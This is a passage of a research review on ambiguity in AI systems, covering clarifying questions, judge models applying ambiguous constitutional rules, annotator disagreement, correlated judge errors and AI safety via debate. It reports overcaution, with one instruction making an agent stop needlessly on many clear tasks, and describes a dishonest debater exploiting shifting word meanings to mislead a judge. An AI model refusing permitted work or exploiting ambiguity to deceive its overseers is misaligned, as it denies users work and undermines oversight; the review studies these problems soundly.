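Rating one response at a time would strengthen this effect. Suppose the likeliest reading of a question is right 70% of the time. A rater who sees only the next message will be satisfied with a direct answer 70% of the time, while a clarifying question leaves the user without an answer. The clarifying question can get a better rating only if the rater sees what follows. Ellinger and Groh cite work by Herlihy and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues, who argue that rating has usually focused on single exchanges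 and that raters favor long answers covering every possibility.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In the tests of agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as its predecessor at distinguishing tasks it should complete from tasks it should stop (d′ of 1.32, compared with 1.27), but its criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76, which means it was readier to act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding action in training would have this effect, but many other things changed between the two versions. Among Claude models the criterion fell, from 0.29 for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to 0.01 for Opus 4.7.

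The tests may also encourage answers. A model told to answer a trivia question has some reason to give its best guess. To test the training explanation directly, researchers could train one copy of a model on ratings of single replies and another on ratings of whole conversations, then compare how often each asks for clarification on clear and ambiguous questions.

### Teaching models to ask

Training can change this habit. Ellinger and Groh trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to make the better of two responses more likely. The 1,388 training pairs were all about things that can fly, and the test questions were about other properties, such as being sweet or able to swim. Before training, the model gave a plain answer to 92% of questions that could refer to two things. Afterwards, it did so for 4%, hedged on 36% and asked for clarification on 60%.

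The change carried over to a different task, defining words with several meanings. The trained model more often gave or acknowledged more than one meaning, and in French the share of answers that did so rose from 15% to 98%. But every question in the main test had two possible referents, so the test doesn't show how often the trained model would ask needlessly when only one object could fly.

Instructions are an easier way to make models ask for clarification. Liu, Zhang and colleagues told three agents to check that each request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. The table shows how often the agents did either, for whatever reason, not only ambiguity.

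| Model | Extra instruction | Held back correctly | Held back needlessly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 44% | 5% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 75% | 12% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 43% | 8% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 67% | 10% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 79% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 93% | 41% | 1.8 |

The instruction helped the two models that had rarely held back, making them more sensitive as well as more cautious. Some of that gain may be specific to the test, because the researchers knew which problems the test contained when they wrote the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 became more cautious without becoming much more sensitive, and the share of clear tasks it completed fell from 76% to 56%.

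Needless questions would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most tasks are probably clear. Suppose only 100 tasks out of 1,000 give an agent a reason to stop. At the rates in the table, the instruction would make Claude Opus 4.7 stop correctly on 14 more tasks and needlessly on about 197 more. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures would be 31 and 55. Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra stops prevent.

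### Answering under a stated assumption

A model can often avoid both a silent guess and an extra question by answering the likeliest reading and stating which one it chose. Suppose that reading is right with probability *p*. Asking costs the user *a*, an uncorrected mistake costs *w*, reading the stated assumption costs *s*, and correcting a wrong assumption costs *r*. The expected costs are then

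- asking: *a*
- answering silently: (1 − *p*)*w*
- answering with a stated assumption: *s* + (1 − *p*)*r*

If *p* is 0.8, *a* is 1, *w* is 10, *s* is 0.1 and *r* is 2, the expected loss is 1 for asking, 2 for answering silently and 0.5 for answering with a stated assumption. Stating the assumption is best because most users get what they wanted immediately and the rest can easily correct the model. But if the model has already sent an email or deleted a file, stating the assumption doesn't reduce the harm from a mistake. With *r* equal to 10, the expected loss for a stated assumption rises to 2.1, so the model should ask first.

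Users often correct misunderstandings. Shao and colleagues found that users directly repaired the problem in 49.7% of conversations with friction, for example by supplying missing information or correcting Claude's output. Of those conversations, 61.8% ended productively. A stated assumption should make such corrections easier, because the user doesn't have to infer the model's interpretation from the answer.

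Stating an assumption and answering anyway works only if the model notices the second reading and the user notices the assumption. It also needs room for an explanation, which a judge model doesn't have if it is allowed to return only a label. Users who want something easy to read may lose the explanation too. When Ellinger and Groh asked models for simple language, the share of plain answers to questions with two possible referents rose from an average of 78% to 97%.

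## How judge models apply ambiguous rules

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to comply with a law against library books depicting "sex acts". ChatGPT screened the catalogue so that people didn't have to review each book. "Depict" could cover any mention of sex or only an explicit description, and a list of flagged titles alone wouldn't show which reading ChatGPT had used.

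### From a written rule to a label

Developers use written rules in much the same way to train models. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes its own draft answers using randomly chosen principles and revises them, and the developers train on the revisions. In a second phase, a judge model compares pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle, and the developers use its choices as a reward signal. A content filter works similarly, except that the label determines whether a text is kept or removed.

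Suppose a rule requires responses to "discourage and oppose" slavery. A user asks how slavery worked in ancient Rome, and the assistant gives an accurate, neutral account. The rule could mean that every response must condemn slavery, or only that responses on the subject must not support it.

| Step | What happens | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | The author writes "discourage and oppose" | Wording that allows both readings |
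| Judge's reading | The judge takes the rule to require condemnation | Nothing, unless the judge explains its answer |
| Label | The judge answers "No" | "No", perhaps with a confidence score |
| Use of the label | Training discourages neutral accounts, or a filter removes this one | A slightly different model, or a missing text |

A judge model's label doesn't show that the rule the model applied was ambiguous. Someone who checks the label later can see that a response failed, but not that it would have passed under another reading of the rule.

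A model's explanation can record some of the ambiguity that its final answer leaves out. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 kept the doors shut, even after 16 imaginary hours of shouting and crying. Its explanation mentioned that imprisonment might also count as harm but treated infection as worse, while its final answer was only "Close doors, do not move".

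If a judge model reads a rule differently from one case to the next, the trained model receives conflicting labels. A consistent reading avoids this, but the trained model may then learn a policy that the rule's author never chose. The second problem is harder to notice because the labels look fine. Courts and agencies also settle on single readings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that they usually do so through recognizable procedures, with identifiable authors and reasoning that others can challenge.

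### How often judges disagree about a rule

He and colleagues measured how consistently different models apply the same rules. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and gave them to five open-weight judges: two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma, and Llama 3.3 70B. The judges decided whether the chatbot's answers in real conversations complied with each rule. They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, and the five rules that had divided them most to the full set of 5,000.

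The instructions told each judge to answer "Yes" or "No" with a confidence score and no explanation. He and colleagues then calculated the entropy of the five answers:

D = −Σ *p(y)* log₂ *p(y)*

Here *p(y)* is the share of judges who gave answer *y*. If all five agree, the entropy is zero. If they split 4–1, it is

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

The first dissenter adds 0.72 bits of entropy and the second adds only 0.25, for a total of 0.97 in a 3–2 split. A rule's average entropy therefore mostly reflects how often at least one judge dissents.

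For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85%. One required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other rights, and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Some of this disagreement could come from ordinary mistakes. If a rule were clear but each judge independently got 13% of cases wrong, the five would not all agree in about half of them. For disagreement to reach 85% of cases, each judge would have to be wrong about a third of the time, so mistakes alone probably don't explain the two most divisive rules. Entropy also doesn't distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. A rule to "minimize" risk, for example, is vague about how much risk is acceptable.

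Many conversations probably had nothing to do with equality or the good of humanity. For example, a judge model then has to decide whether an answer about cooking complies because it does nothing wrong or fails because it doesn't mention equality. He et al. note that Constitutional AI has no separate step for checking whether a rule applies.

Their rewording may have made this problem worse. The original constitution asked which of two answers "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", whereas the adapted rule required an answer to support and encourage these things. A judge comparing two recipes can rate them equal on this point, but a judge given only one recipe must pass or fail it. The disagreement rates therefore may not apply to the comparisons for which Anthropic wrote the principles.

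### The reading a judge uses by default

To find out how judge models read rules without guidance, He and colleagues also told them to interpret the rules either narrowly, by their wording, or broadly, by their purpose. Where the two instructions led to opposite answers, they checked which answer matched the judge's original one.

All five models favored the broad reading on average, but their preference varied by rule. The broad reading dominated entirely for a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, while most models favored the narrow reading of a rule about avoiding harm or offense to non-Western cultural traditions.

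A judge model that tends to give one answer could appear to prefer one reading of a rule. If the broad reading usually leads to "Yes", a model that readily answers "Yes" will appear to apply that reading, even if the rule's purpose has no effect on its answers. This is a realistic concern because Dong and colleagues found that some models favor the word "No" regardless of the question.

A single judge can also make an ambiguous rule look clear. In a separate test, He and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 32B twelve different instructions for interpreting each rule. Its answers varied least on the rule about equality, where it almost always gave the same answer whatever the instructions (average entropy was at most 0.029). Yet this rule was one of the two that most divided the five judges.

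### Telling judges how to read

The twelve instructions came from American legal practice. Two were the narrow and broad approaches, and the other ten were based on more specific principles that courts use to interpret statutes. On the five rules that had divided the judges most, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges received no instruction. Telling all five judges to use the same method usually made their answers more consistent.

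No instruction worked for every rule. Most helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only one had a positive net effect with the rule about humanity's benefit. The researchers defined net effect as the average reduction in entropy in cases where judges had disagreed minus the average increase in cases where they had agreed. This measure gives both groups of cases equal weight, although judges had agreed in fewer than 15% of the cases for the rule about humanity's benefit. An instruction can therefore reduce disagreement overall and still have a negative net effect.

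Restricting judges to fewer interpretive strategies can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot. If nine strategies lead to "Yes" and three to "No", the entropy is 0.81 bits. Ruling out six of the nine leaves a 3–3 split, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. Entropy falls only if the remaining strategies agree with one another more than the full set did.

Instructions may be most useful for recording which reading of a rule the principal chose. When a principal tells a judge model to interpret a rule by its purpose, others can see and dispute that choice. But the principal must first know that the rule has more than one reading. Agreement among judges is no advantage if they agree under an instruction that the principal would have rejected.

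### Rewriting the rule

He and colleagues also tried changing the rules. They chose five rules on which Qwen2.5 32B's answers varied most across the twelve instructions, and had a smaller Qwen model rewrite them to reduce the variation. The table shows the average entropy across the instructions for the best versions.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
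| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Do not include content that violates them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
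| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three rewrites replace a requirement with a prohibition. The neutral account of Roman slavery clearly passes the new rule, but the change also commits the rule to one reading. If the author wanted responses to condemn slavery, the new rule is clearer but wrongly omits that requirement.

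Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule is useful. A rule that every response must contain words would produce perfect agreement but no useful labels, because every ordinary response would pass. The rewriting method partly guards against this. In one version, 80% of the rewriting model's reward depended on consistency and 20% on keeping the text similar, letter by letter. But small edits can reverse a rule's meaning. Adding "not" to a rule of 100 characters changes about 4% of the text and lowers the reward by roughly 0.008. The training cases all had an entropy of at least 0.9, so eliminating their disagreement would raise the reward by at least 0.72.

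The researchers therefore asked seven people whether the rewritten rules had substantially changed in meaning, and a majority thought the versions in the table had not. A simpler method, prompting the model to rewrite the rules without training it, did much worse. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

People took part only in this check and did not judge the conversations. The experiment therefore shows where judgments differ between models or change with a model's instructions, but not whether people would find the same rules ambiguous or prefer the same readings.

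The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 replaces the list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Judges might be more consistent if they know what a rule is for, but the explanations could also give them more terms to interpret and more purposes to weigh against each other. The experiment by He and colleagues tested only the older rules, as reworded for that experiment. Researchers could compare the two documents by giving the same judges and human readers the same conversations with each one.

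### How training data hides disagreement

Ambiguity can also disappear when people supply the labels. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections in which several annotators rated the same pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. Most of these disagreements came from differences in what the annotators wanted rather than from errors.

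Underspecified requests contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in each collection. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One answer described the server in the first person, while the other imitated its command line. Either could be what the user wanted. Disagreement about length was about twice as common, so the annotators' split votes alone aren't enough to identify requests with more than one reading.

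Developers often use such preferences to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In a common version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. If three of four annotators prefer A, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. But developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. A 3–1 vote then looks the same as a 4–0 vote, and training pushes the scores apart as if nobody had objected.

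Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model trained on combined ratings from one of the collections. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. The model therefore treated strong disagreement more like a clear preference than like a tie.

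Training on every annotator's rating didn't solve the problem. A single difference in scores can't show whether everyone slightly prefers A or whether most people strongly prefer A and a minority strongly prefers B. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to predict a distribution of scores, which made them better at identifying pairs on which people disagreed.

Judge models consistently chose a winner even when people disagreed, and sometimes penalized a chatbot for asking about an underspecified request. Training on these verdicts could discourage clarifying questions, as human ratings of single replies may also do.

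### When more than one label is acceptable

Before using a judge model, developers usually check how often it agrees with human raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show why this check can favor the wrong judge. Most rating tasks use forced choice, where raters must pick one label. Raters can instead give a response set, which contains every label they consider reasonable. A rater who thinks a comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic would select both.

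An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates the influences on a forced choice with the equation

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who would accept each set of labels after careful thought. E represents mistakes, such as overlooking an acceptable label, and F represents how raters pick one label from the set they have in mind. The result, O, is the share of raters who choose each label. Ordinary rating data contain only O.

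Suppose every rater accepts both "toxic" and "not toxic" as labels for a comment, and nobody makes a mistake. When forced to choose one, people pick "not toxic" 90% of the time, perhaps because they give the writer the benefit of the doubt. Judge A also accepts both labels but picks "toxic" 90% of the time. Judge B accepts only "not toxic".

| | Accepts "toxic" | Accepts "not toxic" | Picks "not toxic" when forced | Agreement with people's majority label |
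|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 90% | |
| Judge A | 100% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Judge B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Judge A accepts exactly the same labels as people do, while Judge B misses one of them. Yet on the usual measure, Judge B gets a perfect score and Judge A gets a terrible one. If the principal wants to remove every comment that at least half of readers could reasonably call toxic, Judge A would correctly remove this one and Judge B would let it through.

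Forced choices also conceal whether people disagree. A 60–40 vote could mean that 60% of raters accept only one label and 40% accept only the other, or that everyone accepts both and more people happen to pick the first. Raters in the first case may not realize that another reading exists, while those in the second have recognized that both labels are reasonable.

Even a small number of hidden second answers can affect a filter. Suppose 30% of raters choose "toxic", and 30% of those who choose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". The share who accept "toxic" is then

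0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.51

The comment now crosses a 50% threshold, although fewer than a third of raters called it toxic when they had to choose.

Judge models differ widely in how they choose between acceptable labels. In the earlier version's test of summary fluency, when a judge chose a negative label, the chance that it would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge. Two judges could therefore give the same label but differ greatly in how often they would accept another.

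Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of selecting a judge across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. They found that, in the worst case, a judge selected with the usual agreement scores performed 31% worse than one selected with response sets. In the earlier version, the researchers had response sets from the models but only forced choices from people, so they estimated what people would have accepted under a range of assumptions. The size of the gap depends on how often real raters would accept more than one answer.

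The remedy requires fairly little extra data. In the earlier experiments, collecting both kinds of answer for only 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for all of them. Developers can also add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. This would show which items have more than one acceptable label, though developers would still have to ask raters why.

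Choosing a judge model for its agreement with a panel can also favor the majority's reading of an ambiguous rule. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes Thai bar-exam grading in which three examiners split between two coherent readings where the regulations gave no guidance. Of the 26 models tested, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range.

### Legal wording and ordinary readers

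American judges often interpret a legal term by asking how ordinary speakers would understand it. In an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning. The answers would be useful only if they matched how ordinary people understand the word and didn't depend on how the judge phrased the question.

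*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions by asking 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, using 138 scenarios that Waldon and colleagues had already given to people. The question had nine phrasings. Some reversed "yes or no" or added "not", and others asked whether the model disagreed with a statement. Most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, but the test also included GPT-4.

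Three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the simplest question. Only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same judgment under every phrasing. About eight would be expected if each answer were decided by a coin toss.

The models' judgments could be inconsistent for reasons other than guessing. A model that always answers "yes" will contradict itself when the question contains "not", and some phrasings were hard to follow, such as asking whether someone disagrees that John is not covered. Without the four most troublesome phrasings, judgments were consistent 33% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 scenarios, so it was much more consistent than the headline result suggests.

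GPT-4 also came closest to people's answers. With the simplest question and the best possible cut-off, its probabilities predicted the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The probabilities also accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the policy applied. A judge's probabilities can therefore contain some information about human disagreement that a yes-or-no label does not include.

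However, GPT-4's certainty was a poor guide to how much people agreed with each other. Based on the line of best fit, about 30% of people still thought a policy applied when GPT-4 was certain it didn't, and about 18% didn't say it applied when GPT-4 was certain it did.

In one scenario, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and leaks. The policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did. The question was specifically about how people would understand "internal source", which could well include a bathtub. People may have rejected the claim because paint isn't water, in which case GPT-4 interpreted "internal source" but overlooked the word "water".

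Martínez is more optimistic, concluding that models can track ordinary readers at least as well as courts do. In that study, as Purushothama and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items from real cases. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should still hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning. The comparison with courts is fair, but a court's opinion gives the losing side an interpretation to challenge.

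Newer models may have solved only the problem of sensitivity to wording. In a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which Purushothama and colleagues also describe, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively consistent when the question was reworded, but its answers still did not correspond well to people's.

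## When judge models agree on a reading that people dispute

Consistent answers from a judge model can look like evidence that a rule is clear, even when people read the rule differently. The same mistake is possible with a whole panel of judges, since developers often keep only the cases on which enough judges agree. The argument that model supervision misses important ambiguities has four steps:

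1. People who read a text divide between two readings.
2. The judge models all settle on one reading.
3. The supervisor, who may be a person or another model, takes their agreement as a sign that the text is clear.
4. Nobody tells the principal, the person or organisation the judges work for, that another reading exists.

The argument depends on all four steps. If people all read the text the same way, the judges' agreement is harmless. If the judges are as divided as people, their disagreement will expose the ambiguity. If the supervisor tells the principal about the second reading, the principal can choose between the two.

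### How agreement can hide a split

Suppose 60% of people read a text one way and 40% read it the other way. Five people who read it independently will all agree with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or 9%. Now suppose five judge models each independently choose the majority's reading with probability 0.95. They will all agree with probability 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵, or 77%. Five people would reveal the ambiguity 91% of the time, but five models would reveal it only 23% of the time.

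The models will agree even more often if their choices are correlated. In a simple version, all five copy a single model's choice with probability ρ and otherwise choose independently, so the chance of agreement is

ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.77

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven developers. At that correlation, the five models would agree 86% of the time. The 86% figure is only an illustration, because Kohli measured the correlation across many texts rather than on one.

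The number of disputed texts also affects what a supervisor can learn from agreement. Suppose people split 60–40 on 200 of 1,000 texts, while on the other 800 every person and model takes the usual reading 98% of the time. The table shows the expected results without any correlation.

| | Five people | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed texts on which all five agree | 18 of 200 | 155 of 200 |
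| Clear texts on which all five agree | 723 of 800 | 723 of 800 |
| Share of agreed texts that are disputed | 2% | 18% |

Agreement among five people lowers the chance that a text is disputed from 20% to 2%, but agreement among five models lowers it only to 18%. The supervisor therefore learns almost nothing from the models' agreement about whether people would agree. If principals read like everyone else, 40% of them will have meant the reading that the models rejected when a text is disputed.

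### Whether judges share a standard of their own

The 0.95 in this example is assumed, but several studies have found that models agree with one another in ways that people don't share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human raters on 1,182 chatbot answers about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

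| Rubric | Two people | Two models | A model and a person | Model–person agreement as a share of agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |

Mukherjee and colleagues classify the first two rubrics as subjective and task quality as checkable, because an answer either meets the task's constraints or doesn't. If models and people applied the same standard and were equally inconsistent, a model would agree with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. On the subjective rubrics, models agreed with people much less than that, so the models seem to share a standard that differs from people's.

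These results compare scores and don't measure whether anyone noticed an ambiguity. A model could recognize that "acceptable" has two readings and still have to give one score. The models may also have known some of the languages less well than the raters did. A general difference in how models read rubrics wouldn't explain why the gap between model–model and model–person agreement ranged from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. Whether "hallucinations" is a subjective rubric is also debatable, since whether an answer invented something is usually a matter of fact.

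Averaging more judges helped, but only up to a limit. If the trend in Mukherjee and colleagues' results continued, the average of an unlimited number of similar judges would correlate at about 0.40 with two people's average score for linguistic acceptability, compared with about 0.43 for a third person's scores. For hallucinations, the figures were almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.44. Matching a third person is an easy standard to meet, however, because averaging removes the judges' random errors, while a single person's ratings still contain all of theirs. On task quality, the average of two judges already beat the third person.

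Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether a different kind of judge makes different mistakes. Their main example, a model called Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections of human ratings and checked how three ordinary language models had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The expected rate would be about 50% if their errors were unrelated to Jev's.

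Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Six of the collections had several raters per item, and 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors there were on items the raters disagreed on. For those items, the answer counted as correct is only the raters' average, rounded to the nearest level. But this can't explain the other ten errors, because the raters all agreed on those items.

Missing details in the rubric may explain more. In a collection of essays by English learners, 36% of the human labels were in the top two levels of the scale, but neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than about 4% of its ratings there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters followed conventions that the judges' written criteria left out. If so, the rubric was underspecified, and the judges all filled the gap in the same way, so they didn't disagree in a way that would have revealed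 it. This explanation is tentative because they arrived at it by examining the errors.

Judge models don't necessarily share this tendency. Given the same criteria, Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's kind, matched the human labels on 51.0% of its essay ratings, about as often as individual raters matched the average of their colleagues (51.4%).

### Unanimous verdicts that most people reject

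Kohli's experiment tests more directly whether agreement is a sign of clarity. The nine models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first establishes the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs, and on 29 of these (9.1%) they disagreed with the human majority. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed with it on about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts.

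Even the 9.1% leaves out many relevant cases. If the judge models unanimously choose a reading that 55% of people chose, their verdict counts as correct, although it hides a nearly even split among people.

All nine models missed the majority's answer on 51 pairs, though they didn't always agree on another answer. On average, 35% of people had chosen the answer the models favored, so the models often gave the answer of a large minority. Thirty-six of the 51 pairs were in the third of the collection on which people disagreed most.

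The models tended to disagree more on pairs that divided people, so their disagreement was still of some use as a warning, but the correlation was only 0.30. Their votes also matched people's less closely on disputed pairs. To match the human distribution, an average of 19% of the models' votes would have had to change on the pairs that people found clearest, and 35% on those that divided people most. Some of this increase comes from having only nine votes, but nine people drawn at random from a population that splits 50–30–20 would be off by only about 18%.

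These figures show that a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests. They don't measure how many ambiguities the models missed, because people also disagree about sentence pairs for reasons other than ambiguity, such as carelessness.

### A gap in the Thai bar exam's grading rules

The Thai bar-exam study is a clearer case because it identifies the exact point that the rules left open. Three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers, using the same official regulation and reference answers. Under the regulation, an answer with the right conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if its reasoning is "good". The regulation does not specify which applies when the reasoning omits the decisive section of the law.

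Three answers to a question about company directors had this problem. The candidates reached the right conclusion from a general rule but never cited the exception for people who act in good faith. The table shows the examiners' scores and those of the three models the researchers studied most closely.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
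|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The examiners and models all saw that the section was missing and disagreed only about how much it mattered. On the first answer, all three models called the reasoning "acceptable", which none of the examiners did. The models' scores were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, but a candidate who gets 5.5 can't tell that one examiner would have given 1 and another 8. On the other two answers, the models were much closer to examiners B and C.

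Most of the 26 models also agreed with examiners B and C. Averaged over the three answers, 16 models' scores were within those examiners' range of 6 to 8, and six more were within a point of it. Three others averaged between A's scores and those of B and C. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, with an average of 2.3, though it gave one of the three answers 5.5. The models that agreed with B and C included large and small ones from many developers.

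*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* reports agreement of 0.77 among the three models and 0.36 among the examiners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly all of the difference comes from a dispute among the examiners over three answers, which the models didn't reproduce. Without those answers, agreement is 0.79 among the models and 0.73 among the examiners. Someone who looked only at the overall figures could easily mistake the models for much more reliable graders.

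The case is persuasive, but it covers only three examiners and one gap in the rules. We don't know how many other examiners would agree with examiner A. If a third would, 26 judges choosing independently in the same proportions would all miss A's reading about once in 38,000 times. If a tenth would, they would all miss it about 6% of the time. The study therefore can't establish whether the models were unusually uniform or examiner A was unusually strict.

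### When choosing one reading is useful

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model produces only one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally settle its meaning. They argue that agreement among judge models could be more troubling than the disagreement other researchers found over constitutional rules, because agreement can create an "illusion of a uniquely correct reading" where disagreement would at least show that a choice exists.

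The harm can also spread beyond the original decision. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic" and then treat the labels as ground truth, later studies and systems that use those labels will also rely on the model's interpretation of "toxic". Changing that interpretation may require relabelling the data and repeating the work that relied on it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and that this is a problem only when it causes one of the harms they describe. A filter that screens millions of posts can't refer each one to its owner.

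Pointing out an ambiguity can do damage. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that diplomats sometimes leave a clause open so that states with different interests can all sign it. Similarly, a committee might agree that a model should be "fair" only because its members never discussed what they meant. A judge model that asked them to choose a meaning could end the agreement. Some principals will want to argue about the meaning before the model makes thousands of decisions for them, but others may reasonably prefer to leave the word open.

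A supervisor therefore needs to report an ambiguity to a principal only when the readings lead to different verdicts, the difference matters to the principal, and the context doesn't settle which reading is right.

### Models that notice what their principals missed

Models could also help people catch ambiguities they would otherwise miss. If a customer and a developer have both signed a requirement without seeing its second meaning, they would benefit from a model that flags it, even if the model also flags many clear requirements. Over-reporting ambiguity may be helpful here, although it lowers a model's score on most tests.

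The requirements study by Shefa and colleagues, which compared models with experts, gives a rough idea of how much extra work false alarms create. The best Anthropic model flagged 47% of faulty requirements and 11% of sound ones. At those rates, a model checking 1,000 requirements, 50 of them faulty, would flag about 24 faulty ones and 105 sound ones. A reviewer would have to dismiss more than four flags for each useful one. This could still be worthwhile if dismissing a flag takes a minute and building the wrong feature takes weeks.

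However, this kind of test can't show whether a model notices real ambiguities that the experts missed, because it counts anything outside the experts' list as a false alarm. To identify those ambiguities, researchers would have to show the flagged requirements to new readers and see whether their interpretations differed.

Over-reporting also helps only if the model has some ability to tell clear texts from ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 flagged nearly all the programming tasks, ambiguous or not, so a reviewer who relied on it would have to reread almost everything. And a model that readily reports ambiguity when asked may report none while applying a rubric, since models often answer questions they would have called ambiguous if asked.

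### Ambiguity as a debating tactic

Ambiguity is harder to deal with when someone benefits from hiding it. AI safety via debate is a proposed method of supervision in which two expert models argue for different answers and a less expert judge picks the winner. The hope is that the honest debater can expose any flaw in the other's argument. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people played all the roles. The debaters argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts.

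In the early debates, the dishonest debater could often avoid answering questions, so the researchers made the debaters narrow their dispute, round by round, to a single claim. This created a new problem because the 250-character limit on each argument made it hard to define terms precisely, and a dishonest debater could claim to have meant whatever was most convenient at the time.

Suppose a dishonest debater argues that there are six whole numbers from 1 to 5, because three lie between 1 and 3 and three lie between 3 and 5. Both claims are true if "between" includes the endpoints, but then the debater has counted 3 twice. If an honest opponent attacks either claim by itself, the debater can defend it by including the endpoints. The argument fails only when someone makes the debater use one meaning of "between" throughout.

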